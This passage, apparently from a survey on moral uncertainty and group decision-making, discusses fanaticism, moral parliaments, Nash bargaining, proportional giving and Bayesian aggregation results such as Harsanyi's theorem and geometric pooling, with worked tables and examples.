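When moral views are weighed by both their probability and their stakes, a very improbable view can decide the outcome if the stakes it assigns are high enough, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left room. The robot's designers have given it 99% credence in a utilitarian view, which favors the left room because the expected number of lives saved there is two instead of one. The other 1% is in a view on which abandoning a person in plain danger is an enormous wrong.

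| Choice | Utilitarian view (99%) | Duty to the person in plain danger (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, and with these scores it would do so for any credence greater than about 1 in 9,000 in the second view.

Infinite stakes cause a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the total for lying is minus infinity. If he also has a little credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, the total for not lying is minus infinity too, and the rule no longer gives an answer.

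Doug could avoid this by giving such views no credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, since serious philosophers have held them. They mainly reply that factual doubt raises the same problem. Someone might have a tiny credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how she should respond. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for facts will also solve it for morality. This is a fair defence of treating the two kinds of doubt alike, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now.

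The known ways to avoid fanaticism all have drawbacks. Ignoring very small probabilities requires an arbitrary cut-off, and many small risks can add up to a large one. If there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter, saving more lives counts for almost nothing near that limit. Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a credence-weighted median, and prove that the resulting rule is never fanatical. But when there are only two moral views, the median is the score on the more probable one. In the first example of this section, the median would be +1, so under this rule the person should act, and the 40% chance of a grave wrong would again count for nothing.

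It is also hard to say how small a credence must be for its influence to be fanatical. Factory farming kills more than 100 billion animals a year, so Barrett and Schmidt suggest that even someone with only 5% credence that it is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation, a view many people would call ordinary caution.

### Doubt about the rule itself

A person who is unsure about morality may also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. She might be torn between maximizing expected choiceworthiness and following My Favourite Theory, then be unsure how to choose between them, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project of weighing moral claims by probability.

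MacAskill and colleagues answer that people do not have infinitely many doubts. Someone can be unsure at any given level without being unsure at every level, and few people can understand what doubt at the fourth level would mean. They suggest that someone who is unsure go up the levels until she reaches a rule she does not doubt, and follow that rule. They add that every theory must at some point apply to people who reject it. Even "Deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" would apply to someone who thought it bad advice.

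Other replies are more modest. Sepielli argues that it may be better to consider more of one's doubts even if one can never consider them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Philip Trammell showed that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rules a person is considering rank her options increasingly alike at higher levels, so she can become certain which option is best while still doubting which rule is correct.

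These replies work better for a single person than for a board. Ben might be certain about expected choiceworthiness, while Chloe is certain about My Favourite Theory. Neither of them would face a regress, but they would still have no shared rule.

### Whose credences a group should use

A group that accepts expected choiceworthiness still needs credences to calculate it. Barrett and Schmidt describe three sources of credences that a government could use, but do not choose among them.

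One option is to use the credences of whoever is considering the question, so that the calculation shows each person what the government should do given her own credences. Suppose that everyone on the board accepts an injury rate of 1%, and that Ben and Chloe both use the scores in Chloe's table. Chloe, who has 30% credence in the 2% limit, gets a total of −6.7 and should refuse the trial. If Ben is 95% sure of that limit, he gets +0.45 and should allow it. If he were only 85% sure, he would get −0.65 and should refuse, even though he would still believe that the trial is probably permissible. So people can make the same choice under this rule while holding different moral views. Tarsney cites evidence that people are usually too confident in their factual judgements and suspects that the same is true of their moral ones, which gives Ben a reason to check his 95%. If he stands by it, he and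 Chloe still get different answers, and the board has no way to choose between them.

A government could instead use only rational credences. Barrett and Schmidt assume that there is a range of these. It may be irrational, for instance, to have high credence in a deeply racist view, but rational to divide one's credence in many different ways among the main moral theories. This works well when every credence in the range leads to the same choice. On the board, a range from 50% to 95% for the 2% limit would not settle the choice, because the choice changes at about 91%. Members who disagree about the limit may also disagree about which credences are rational.

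The remaining source is the population's pooled beliefs, treated as one person's credences. Szabo and colleagues do something similar when they define a credence as the extent to which a society supports a moral view. This would give the board a single answer, but Barrett and Schmidt leave open how to combine people's beliefs, and whether to include everyone, only reasonable people or only those taking part in the decision. Pooling also hides differences in confidence. If 99 people are certain of one view and one person is certain of another, the average is the same as if all 100 were 99% sure of the first.

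Pooling can also give a small minority a lot of power. If nine members of a ten-person board were certain of the 2% limit and the tenth was certain of the 0.2% limit, the total for allowing the trial would be (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −10) = −0.1, so the board should refuse. Members would then have a reason to exaggerate how confident they were and how serious they thought the wrong would be. Ben might also object to the −10, saying that even if the limit is 0.2%, exceeding it with a consenting volunteer is only a minor wrong. Pooling credences does not settle whose score the board should use.

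## The view that rival moral views should bargain or vote

On the third of the five positions, a person in doubt imagines that every moral view she finds credible has a representative, and she does what the representatives would decide together. Each view's influence depends only on her credence in it. This prevents a view with little support from prevailing because it assigns very high stakes, as can happen under expected choiceworthiness.

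The delegates represent moral views, not factual possibilities. Chloe's imaginary delegates would split 70 to 30 between the limits of 0.2% and 2%, but they would all give even odds to an injury rate of 0.1% or 1%. New evidence about the trial would change what every delegate expected from it, while a good moral argument would change how many delegates each side had.

### Reasons to treat the two doubts differently

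Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think that someone torn between moral views should look for the best compromise between them, whereas a rule that averages the views is designed to pick the best gamble. They also point out that the outcomes of factual gambles can usually be measured on a common scale, such as dollars won or points scored, which rival moral views may lack.

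Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, adds that moral doubts, unlike luck with dice, do not even out over many decisions. Someone who bets on a die many times will almost certainly come out ahead by maximizing expected winnings. But if the 0.2% limit is correct, it is correct for every trial, and a board that keeps approving trials with a 1% risk is wrong each time. Some factual doubts do not even out either. If a new virus causes lasting damage that nobody has noticed, it may do so in every trial that uses it, and people still weigh that danger by its probability.

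Lloyd's other argument is that moral views disagree about how to handle factual risk. Suppose someone is sure that she should treat moral doubt like factual doubt, but unsure how cautious to be about factual risks. She must then also be unsure how cautious to be about moral doubt, how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Lloyd thinks she can escape this regress if she stops treating the two kinds of doubt alike. That removes one source of the regress, but she could still doubt whether bargaining is the right method.

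### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliamentary model" that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that one should pursue one's own good, and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person would live mostly for himself but might donate part of his income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other issues to win that one.

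With ordinary voting, a view with 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each issue, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never acts on a less popular option by chance.

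Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made the model more precise. They call the imagined lottery *proportional chances voting*. Before each vote, delegates may trade votes on one issue for votes on another, suggest new options, or agree to support a compromise. Dividing utilitarianism's 90 delegates equally among ten versions of it makes no difference if all the versions favour the same option. A view also can't gain power by treating every issue as momentous, because its number of delegates stays the same.

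### Choosing a dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the model with Kira, who is choosing between three dishes. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are utilitarian: one counts only the welfare of humans, another also counts that of animals such as pigs but not clams, and the third counts that of all animals. The fourth forbids eating pork.

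| Moral view | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Chance of being permissible | | 40% | 50% | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should order the pork pie, because Human Welfare is the view she finds most credible. Under My Favourite Option, she should order the linguine, which has the best chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, the dish least likely to be permissible. Sixty of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, and the ten Animal Welfare delegates strongly oppose the linguine as well. No delegate strongly opposes the curry, though few rank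 it first. The delegates with most at stake would therefore try to bargain votes away from the other two dishes.

Newberry and Ord offer this as a reasonable guess, and it probably requires deals about more than one meal. The Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last, so they would vote for it only in exchange for something beyond this meal. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates prefer the linguine and would also want something in return, such as support on a later issue. Without any deals, the result depends on the 20 No Pork delegates, who accept either alternative to pork. The linguine wins with 50 votes if they all vote for it, but if they all vote for the curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. The No Pork delegates expect a lottery, so they have no reason to worry about splitting the vote against pork.

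### Nash bargaining

Economists have a more exact theory of bargaining, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply to moral views. It is based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. For two views, the solution is the option, or lottery over options, that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores on the two views, and the exponents p₁ and p₂ are the person's credences in those views. The *disagreement point*, d₁ and d₂, gives the scores of what would happen if the parties failed to agree. The formula multiplies the two views' gains from agreement, giving more weight to the gain of the more credible view. An option that scores below the disagreement point on either view cannot be the solution.

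Suppose that a person has 60% credence in View 1 and 40% in View 2, and that disagreement would score 0 on both.

| Option | View 1 (60%) | View 2 (40%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery: 60% A, 40% C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Option B wins, and it would win for any credence in View 1 between 30% and 70%. At 80%, the solution would be a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

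Expected choiceworthiness also favours B on these scores, but multiplying all of View 2's scores by 1,000 makes it favour C, with an expected total of 400 against about 280 for B. The product still favours B, because it changes by the same factor for every option. Nash bargaining therefore needs no common scale for the two views, and nobody can gain influence just by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

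The formula needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what this would be when the bargainers are imaginary. They suggest that each view could receive the lowest score available to it, that the parties could draw lots, with each view's chance of dictating the choice equal to its credence, or that the person could do nothing. The choice of disagreement point matters because a party with a lot to lose from a breakdown is in a weak position. Even a view with 1% credence can prevail if a breakdown would be disastrous on the 99% view and only slightly worse than losing on the 1% view.

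### Dividing a budget

The disagreement point is easier to choose when the parties have something to divide. Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has 60% credence in a view on which global health charities are by far the best cause, and 40% in a view that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks she should divide the money 60/40.

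The methods in the previous section do not support the 60/40 split. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both direct all the money to global health, and expected choiceworthiness usually does too. Suppose, for example, that on each view a dollar does five times as much good at its preferred charity as at the other. If she gives h% to health, the expected total is 260 + 0.8h, which is 308 for the 60/40 split and 340 for giving everything to health.

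Nash bargaining gives the 60/40 split if, on each view, every extra dollar adds the same value and the disagreement point is either the lottery or each view's lowest score. But suppose the health view is risk-averse, so that its score for a donation is the square root of the share going to health charities. That share then falls from 60% to about 50% if the disagreement point is the lottery, and to about 43% if it is the lowest scores. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral view should get less money because it is risk-averse.

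Under his *property rights theory*, each view's representative instead owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view, and may spend or trade it. The banker's two representatives have nothing to gain from trading, so each spends its own share, which gives a 60/40 split. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a similar theory that uses the proportional split as the disagreement point in the Nash formula.

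Trading matters when separate spending would be wasteful. In one of their cases, Jane is evenly split between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If half her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the effects cancel out. On both views, malaria nets would do some good, but less than the favourite cause. If spending everything on the favourite cause scores 10 on each view, the opposite cause −10 and nets 3, then splitting the money between the two causes scores 0 on both views. The representatives would therefore agree to buy nets.

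Lloyd replaces the Nash formula because it applies only to views that evaluate factual risks by expected utility, and some moral views do not. In his alternative, each party ranks the deals that everyone would accept, excluding any deal that is worse for someone than another deal and better for nobody. The winner is the deal whose lowest ranking from any party is highest. If there were three deals and only one was everybody's first or second choice, that deal would win. Because this method uses only rankings, each view can keep its own attitude to factual risk.

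The appeal of splitting could still be a bias. Many investors who choose from four bond funds and one stock fund put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while others who choose from four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths in stocks. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral doubt survives reflection much better than the investors' habit does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different problem. If every extra dollar is as valuable as the last on each view, their formula rates the 60/40 split and a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to health as equally good. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, so the formula may not capture why people want to split.

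Some people also divide money in this way when their doubts are partly factual. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has divided funds among "worldviews" that combine moral and factual assumptions. This practice supports proportional giving, but not the claim that only moral disagreements call for it.

### Trading across decisions

Bargaining works best when the parties care most about different things. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. On the utilitarian view, killing the one is slightly better, but reducing extinction risk matters much more. On the common-sense view, helping the homeless is slightly better, but it matters much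 more that she not kill.

| Combined choice | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If Jenny settles both matters together, each view concedes the issue that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction. If she settles them separately, the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin each time. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each view's expected score is 0 instead of 9.

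Taking decisions one at a time can also make a parliament inconsistent. Suppose three views have equal credence. From best to worst, the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord argue that separate votes can lead to a series of choices that every view ranks below some other series, but that a single vote on everything a person will ever do would be too complicated to give practical guidance.

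Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person should bundle all the choices she can make now. This rule is sensible for Jenny, who can easily settle her two choices at once. But nobody can settle a whole life at once, so the rule makes the answer depend on how far ahead a person can plan. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the issues are morally independent of each other.

In Lloyd's theory, representatives can also make contracts about future decisions. If the person's credences later change, an old contract may favour a view she has since rejected. Lloyd solves this by working out what the representatives would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence.

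Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019, partly because of the bundling problem, that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They leave the question open in the published version of their paper (2024).

### When an option is not for sale

A boundary dispute often concerns an act that can't be done in part. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man into its path, which would kill him. The person who could push him has 10% credence in a view that requires pushing him and 90% in a view that forbids it. Even if it were possible to use only the man's legs to slow the trolley and save one stranger, doing so would still violate his rights.

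One solution is to give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in its view. Here the two sides have nothing to offer each other, so there is a 10% chance that the man will die. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, the three suggest that the person take whichever option has the best chance of winning after any deals are made, which here means not pushing him.

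This avoids the lottery but ignores the stakes whenever the parties cannot make a deal. If the credences were reversed, she would push the man to his death, and the 10% chance that this gravely violated his rights would not affect her decision. My Favourite Option has the same flaw. The representative of the view that forbids pushing could offer concessions on other issues in exchange for the other side's ticket, but only if there were other issues to decide. The representative of a view that absolutely forbids killing might also give up all influence over other issues to prevent one killing. The constraint would hold only if its representative had enough to trade, although a constraint is supposed to hold without any trade.

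Sometimes one moral view has no reason to trade because it accepts either outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a man choosing between buying his dream car and donating the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits both, but has some credence in a view that requires him to donate. Both views permit giving everything, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness tends to favour it even if he thinks the demanding view is unlikely. In their theory, he may give everything, but he may also give only the share that matches his credence in the demanding view. Giving each view influence in proportion to his credence in it therefore limits what an improbable view can require. This is attractive when the view requires him to give money, but much less so when it forbids a killing.

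### What people call a good compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer compromises that maximize a sum or those that maximize Nash's product. They asked participants in the United States to imagine that a health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by reducing waiting times or the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

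In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save each group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, $203 to $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

The researchers ran four versions of the survey, three with charts and one without, with 102 participants each. Each version produced 216 responses to scenarios in which the two rules gave different results.

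| Version | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Without charts | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| With charts | 145–165 (67–76%) | 24–38 (11–18%) |

The other responses favoured the remaining proposal, and random guessing would have given each proposal about 33% of responses. Participants preferred the proposal with the highest product even when they saw only a chart that represented the sum as an area. They also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group.

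The version without charts is harder to interpret because many participants may have struggled with the numbers. Even when both rules recommended the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 responses (42%). The sample was also selective, since only about 20% of those who took a qualifying test on reading charts passed it.

The results suggest that many people want a compromise to give everyone a reasonable share. They provide less support for bargaining between moral views, because the groups in the survey all wanted more of the same benefit and none thought a proposal was morally forbidden. Choosing the option with the largest product of benefits is also equivalent to choosing the one with the largest sum of their logarithms. Participants may therefore simply have thought that a group's hundredth dollar matters less than its first, which is compatible with adding up values.

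### From imaginary delegates to real people

A board's members could try to bargain as the model's delegates do. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates are honest and believe in a lottery that never takes place, but a board can't assume this of real members, who would soon discover that there is no lottery. Moore and colleagues describe how a compromise can fail under proportional chances voting. Suppose two minorities both dislike the largest group's choice and share a second-best option. Each does better by voting for its own favourite while the other votes for the compromise, so neither supports the compromise unless they can make a binding deal.

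Real boards at least have a disagreement point. If the vaccine trial cannot go ahead unless Ben and Chloe agree, Chloe gets the result she wants when they fail to agree, and nothing Ben can offer would make a 1% risk permissible in her view. If the trial goes ahead unless they agree to stop it, Ben has the advantage. They might still find a design both could accept, using a weaker strain of the virus and closer monitoring to bring the risk below 0.2%. Otherwise, the outcome depends on who benefits from the default, which has no bearing on whose limit is correct.

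## The view that probabilities and values should be pooled separately

The fourth position, which comes from social choice theory, is that a group should combine its members' probabilities into a single probability for each way the world might be, and separately combine their utilities into a single utility for each outcome. The group should then choose the option with the highest expected utility, as Jill did when she chose a drug. Ben and Chloe would not have to bargain, because the board would work out its decision from one estimate of the risk and one set of values.

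A group that decides this way can reject an option that every member prefers. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described such a case in 1968. In *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Metschl gives a version in which Alice and Bob must choose between options X and Y without knowing which of two states the world is in.

| | Probability of states 1 and 2 | Utility of X in each state | Utility of Y in each state | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
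|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2, 0.8 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7, 0.3 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.45, 0.55 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer Y, but averaging their probabilities and values separately favours X. Alice prefers Y because it suits her in state 2, which she thinks is likely, and Bob prefers it because it suits him in state 1, which he thinks is likely. In either state, one of them will wish they had chosen X.

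Raiffa thought a group in this position should follow the averages. It would then have to give up the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The conflict does not arise when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group ranks options by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

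u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here u₀ is the group's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the members' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are weights, and b is a constant that never affects a choice.

An example shows why the group must add up its members' utilities. Suppose a hospital has two patients, each with a utility of 1 if treated and 0 if not. The hospital could toss a coin to decide which patient to treat, or to decide whether to treat both or neither. Each patient has a 50% chance of treatment either way, so both are indifferent, and by Harsanyi's condition the hospital must be indifferent too. If treating neither is worth 0, the value of treating both must therefore equal the value of treating the first plus the value of treating the second. This means the hospital can't prefer the second toss on the grounds that it treats the patients alike.

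Harsanyi saw the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) notes that this reading is controversial, because numbers that represent someone's preferences between gambles may not measure that person's well-being. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. It allows a group to give a member's values zero or negative weight unless the group adopts a stronger unanimity condition.

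### Why the theorem fails when probabilities differ

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that pool probabilities and values separately. Such a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values depend only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any probabilities on which everyone agrees. They proved that, when members disagree about the facts, the group can satisfy the Pareto principle only with a dictatorial rule for probabilities, under which it always adopts the probabilities of one particular member.

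Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that a similar problem arises even when the members' preferences are held fixed. Under some technical conditions, the Pareto principle again leads to dictatorship. A stronger version of the principle also requires the group to prefer an option that some members prefer and nobody opposes. No solution satisfies this version unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

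The reason appears when one writes out the sums for two people. Let u₁(s) and u₂(s) be the utilities that an option would give them in state s, and let p₁(s) and p₂(s) be the probabilities they assign to that state. If the group respects every unanimous preference, its score for the option must be a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

a₁ × Σ p₁(s)u₁(s) + a₂ × Σ p₂(s)u₂(s)

But a group with its own probabilities p₀ would calculate this instead:

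Σ p₀(s) × [a₁u₁(s) + a₂u₂(s)]

The first formula multiplies each person's utility by that person's own probability, and the second multiplies both utilities by the group's probability. If some options affect only one of the two people, the formulas can give the same result for every option only if everyone with a non-zero weight has the same probabilities as the group. So if two people's probabilities differ, the group must give zero weight to the values of at least one of them.

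### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto principle for this result. In their example, two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%:

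- Expected utility of fighting, for each man = (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × −5) = 0.1
- Expected utility of not fighting = 0

Both men prefer to fight, so the Pareto principle requires society to prefer the duel too. But no shared belief could support both preferences, because the first man should fight only if his chance of winning is more than about 83%, and the second only if the first man's chance is less than about 17%. Whatever the true chance is, the winner will gain 1 and the loser will lose 5, for a total of −4.

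Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The members disagree about both facts and values, and the two disagreements cancel out. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that such an agreement has no force. Someone who ranks options for a group needs reasons for the ranking. People's preferences are not in themselves reasons, so the ranking has to draw on the reasons behind them. In the duel those reasons contradict each other, since nobody can consistently believe that each man will probably win.

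On Mongin's view, unanimous votes can still have authority. Voters might unanimously elect a president even though some of them prefer another candidate, and democratic principles can make the result legitimate. Ana and Ben could likewise be bound by a board vote that they reached for incompatible reasons.

People can also agree on a voting rule for incompatible reasons. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups therefore welcome a two-thirds majority rule, though at most one group's belief can be true.

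### Respecting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and his co-authors keep the Pareto principle for cases in which people agree about the facts. They define a *lottery* as an option for which everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. Their condition is that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group satisfies it exactly when both its probabilities and its utilities are weighted sums of its members':

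p₀ = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ, where the weights v₁ to vₙ add up to 1

u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, up to a constant

The formula for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The formula for probabilities is more surprising, since the condition covers only cases in which nobody disagrees about the probabilities. The proof starts with an event that everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between a bet that gives a good outcome if the event happens and a bad one if it doesn't, and the reverse bet. The group must be indifferent as well, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to events whose probabilities people disagree about.

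With equal weights, the two duellists' pooled probability that the first man will win is 50%. The average utility is −2 whoever wins, so the pair should not fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement does not justify a duel. They do not claim to settle whether society should allow duels.

Metschl considers the repair radical because it disregards a unanimous preference whenever people's probabilities for the outcomes differ. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test that disregards fewer agreements. Each person keeps their own values but re-evaluates the options using every other person's probabilities, and the agreement counts only if everyone's preference stays the same. The duellists fail this test too, since each would have an expected utility of (0.15 × 1) + (0.85 × −5) = −4.1 if he accepted his opponent's view of the odds. Metschl still worries that people may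 insist on a unanimous choice even when they know they reached it from conflicting beliefs.

The condition may also cover too many cases. People can agree on a probability because each lacks information that another has. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) discuss this as "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely strains of a virus, and strains 1 and 4 are dangerous. One doctor has a test result that leaves only strains 1 and 2, and another has one that leaves only strains 1 and 3. Both doctors put the danger at 50%, so treating the patient counts as a lottery in the required sense. Yet the two results together show that the patient has strain 1 and is certainly in danger.

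### Telling bets from other agreements

A later condition allows some agreements between people whose beliefs differ. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares three exchanges. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they trade fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they bet a dollar each. In the third, Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She is 90% sure it would succeed but is unwilling to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to invest the $1 million for half the profit.

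Only the bet depends on the difference in beliefs. Agnes and Barry would both still want their deal if they both accepted her 90%, but no single probability would make both Ann and Bill want to bet. The *no-betting condition* therefore requires that everyone affected prefer the new option given their own beliefs. It also requires, as the duel does not satisfy, that there be at least one belief they could all hold and still all prefer that option.

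Ana and Ben's agreement to allow the vaccine trial passes the no-betting condition, because if both put the risk at 0.1%, as Ana does, the risk would be within both their limits. The agreement would fail Levi's test, because Ana would oppose the trial if she accepted Ben's estimate of 1%. Under the no-betting condition, their agreement therefore counts as more like an investment than a duel, even though it could end if they discussed the evidence. Passing the condition shows that two people could have agreed for compatible reasons, which is weaker than showing that they have good reasons.

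The condition requires a belief that everyone could share, but not shared values. Gilboa and colleagues justify this by saying that tastes cannot be wrong, while at least one of two people with incompatible beliefs must be mistaken. They also cite the economist Robert Aumann, who observed that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities but not about what one's tastes should be. This argument is convincing for a preference between apples and bananas, but less clearly so for a limit on the risk to volunteers, if people can be mistaken about morality.

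### Linear and geometric pooling

The weighted average of probabilities in the 2004 theorem is known as *linear pooling*. In *geometric pooling*, a group instead multiplies its members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two people, the probability of a state s is:

- Linear pooling: p₀(s) = v₁p₁(s) + v₂p₂(s)
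- Geometric pooling: p₀(s) = k × p₁(s)^v₁ × p₂(s)^v₂, where k does the rescaling

Dietrich uses a variant of the duel to show how the two methods respond to new evidence. In this variant, the first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
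| Second man's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Geometric pool | 50% | 12% | 37% |

Both men learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each man drops that possibility and scales up the other two in proportion. The first man is now 94% sure that he is stronger, while the second thinks each of them is equally likely to be stronger. The pair could either pool these new probabilities or apply Bayes' rule to their old pooled probabilities. In this variant the second man does not mind dying, so the pair's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does.

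| Method | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Pair's expected utility of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, pooling before the news | 83% | 17% | +0.08 |
| Linear, pooling after the news | 72% | 28% | −0.19 |
| Geometric, in either order | 80% | 20% | +0.01 |

With linear pooling, the pair should fight if they pool before hearing the news but not if they pool afterwards. Anyone who controlled when a group received information could therefore change its decision. A group that revises its probabilities inconsistently can also accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends this argument from individuals to groups and concludes that a group should also follow Bayes' rule.

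Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether people update on evidence before or after they pool. Dietrich proves that a group can maximize expected utility, follow Bayes' rule and satisfy a minimal Pareto condition if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities geometrically. The Pareto condition applies only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to everything. He also proves that no other method meets all three requirements while ensuring that small changes in opinion have only small effects. Geometric pooling also gives the right answer in the case of the two doctors. Each test result excludes strains that the other leaves open, so the product of the doctors' probabilities is zero for every strain except strain 1.

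This feature of geometric pooling is a drawback when someone is wrongly certain. If one member with any weight gives a state a probability of zero, the group must do so too, whatever evidence the others have. Geometric pooling can also give an event a different probability if the group divides the possibilities more finely, for example by listing the reasons why the second man might win. Linear pooling avoids this as long as the members' own probabilities stay the same. Dietrich replies that these probabilities would often change, since people who become aware of new possibilities tend to revise their other beliefs.

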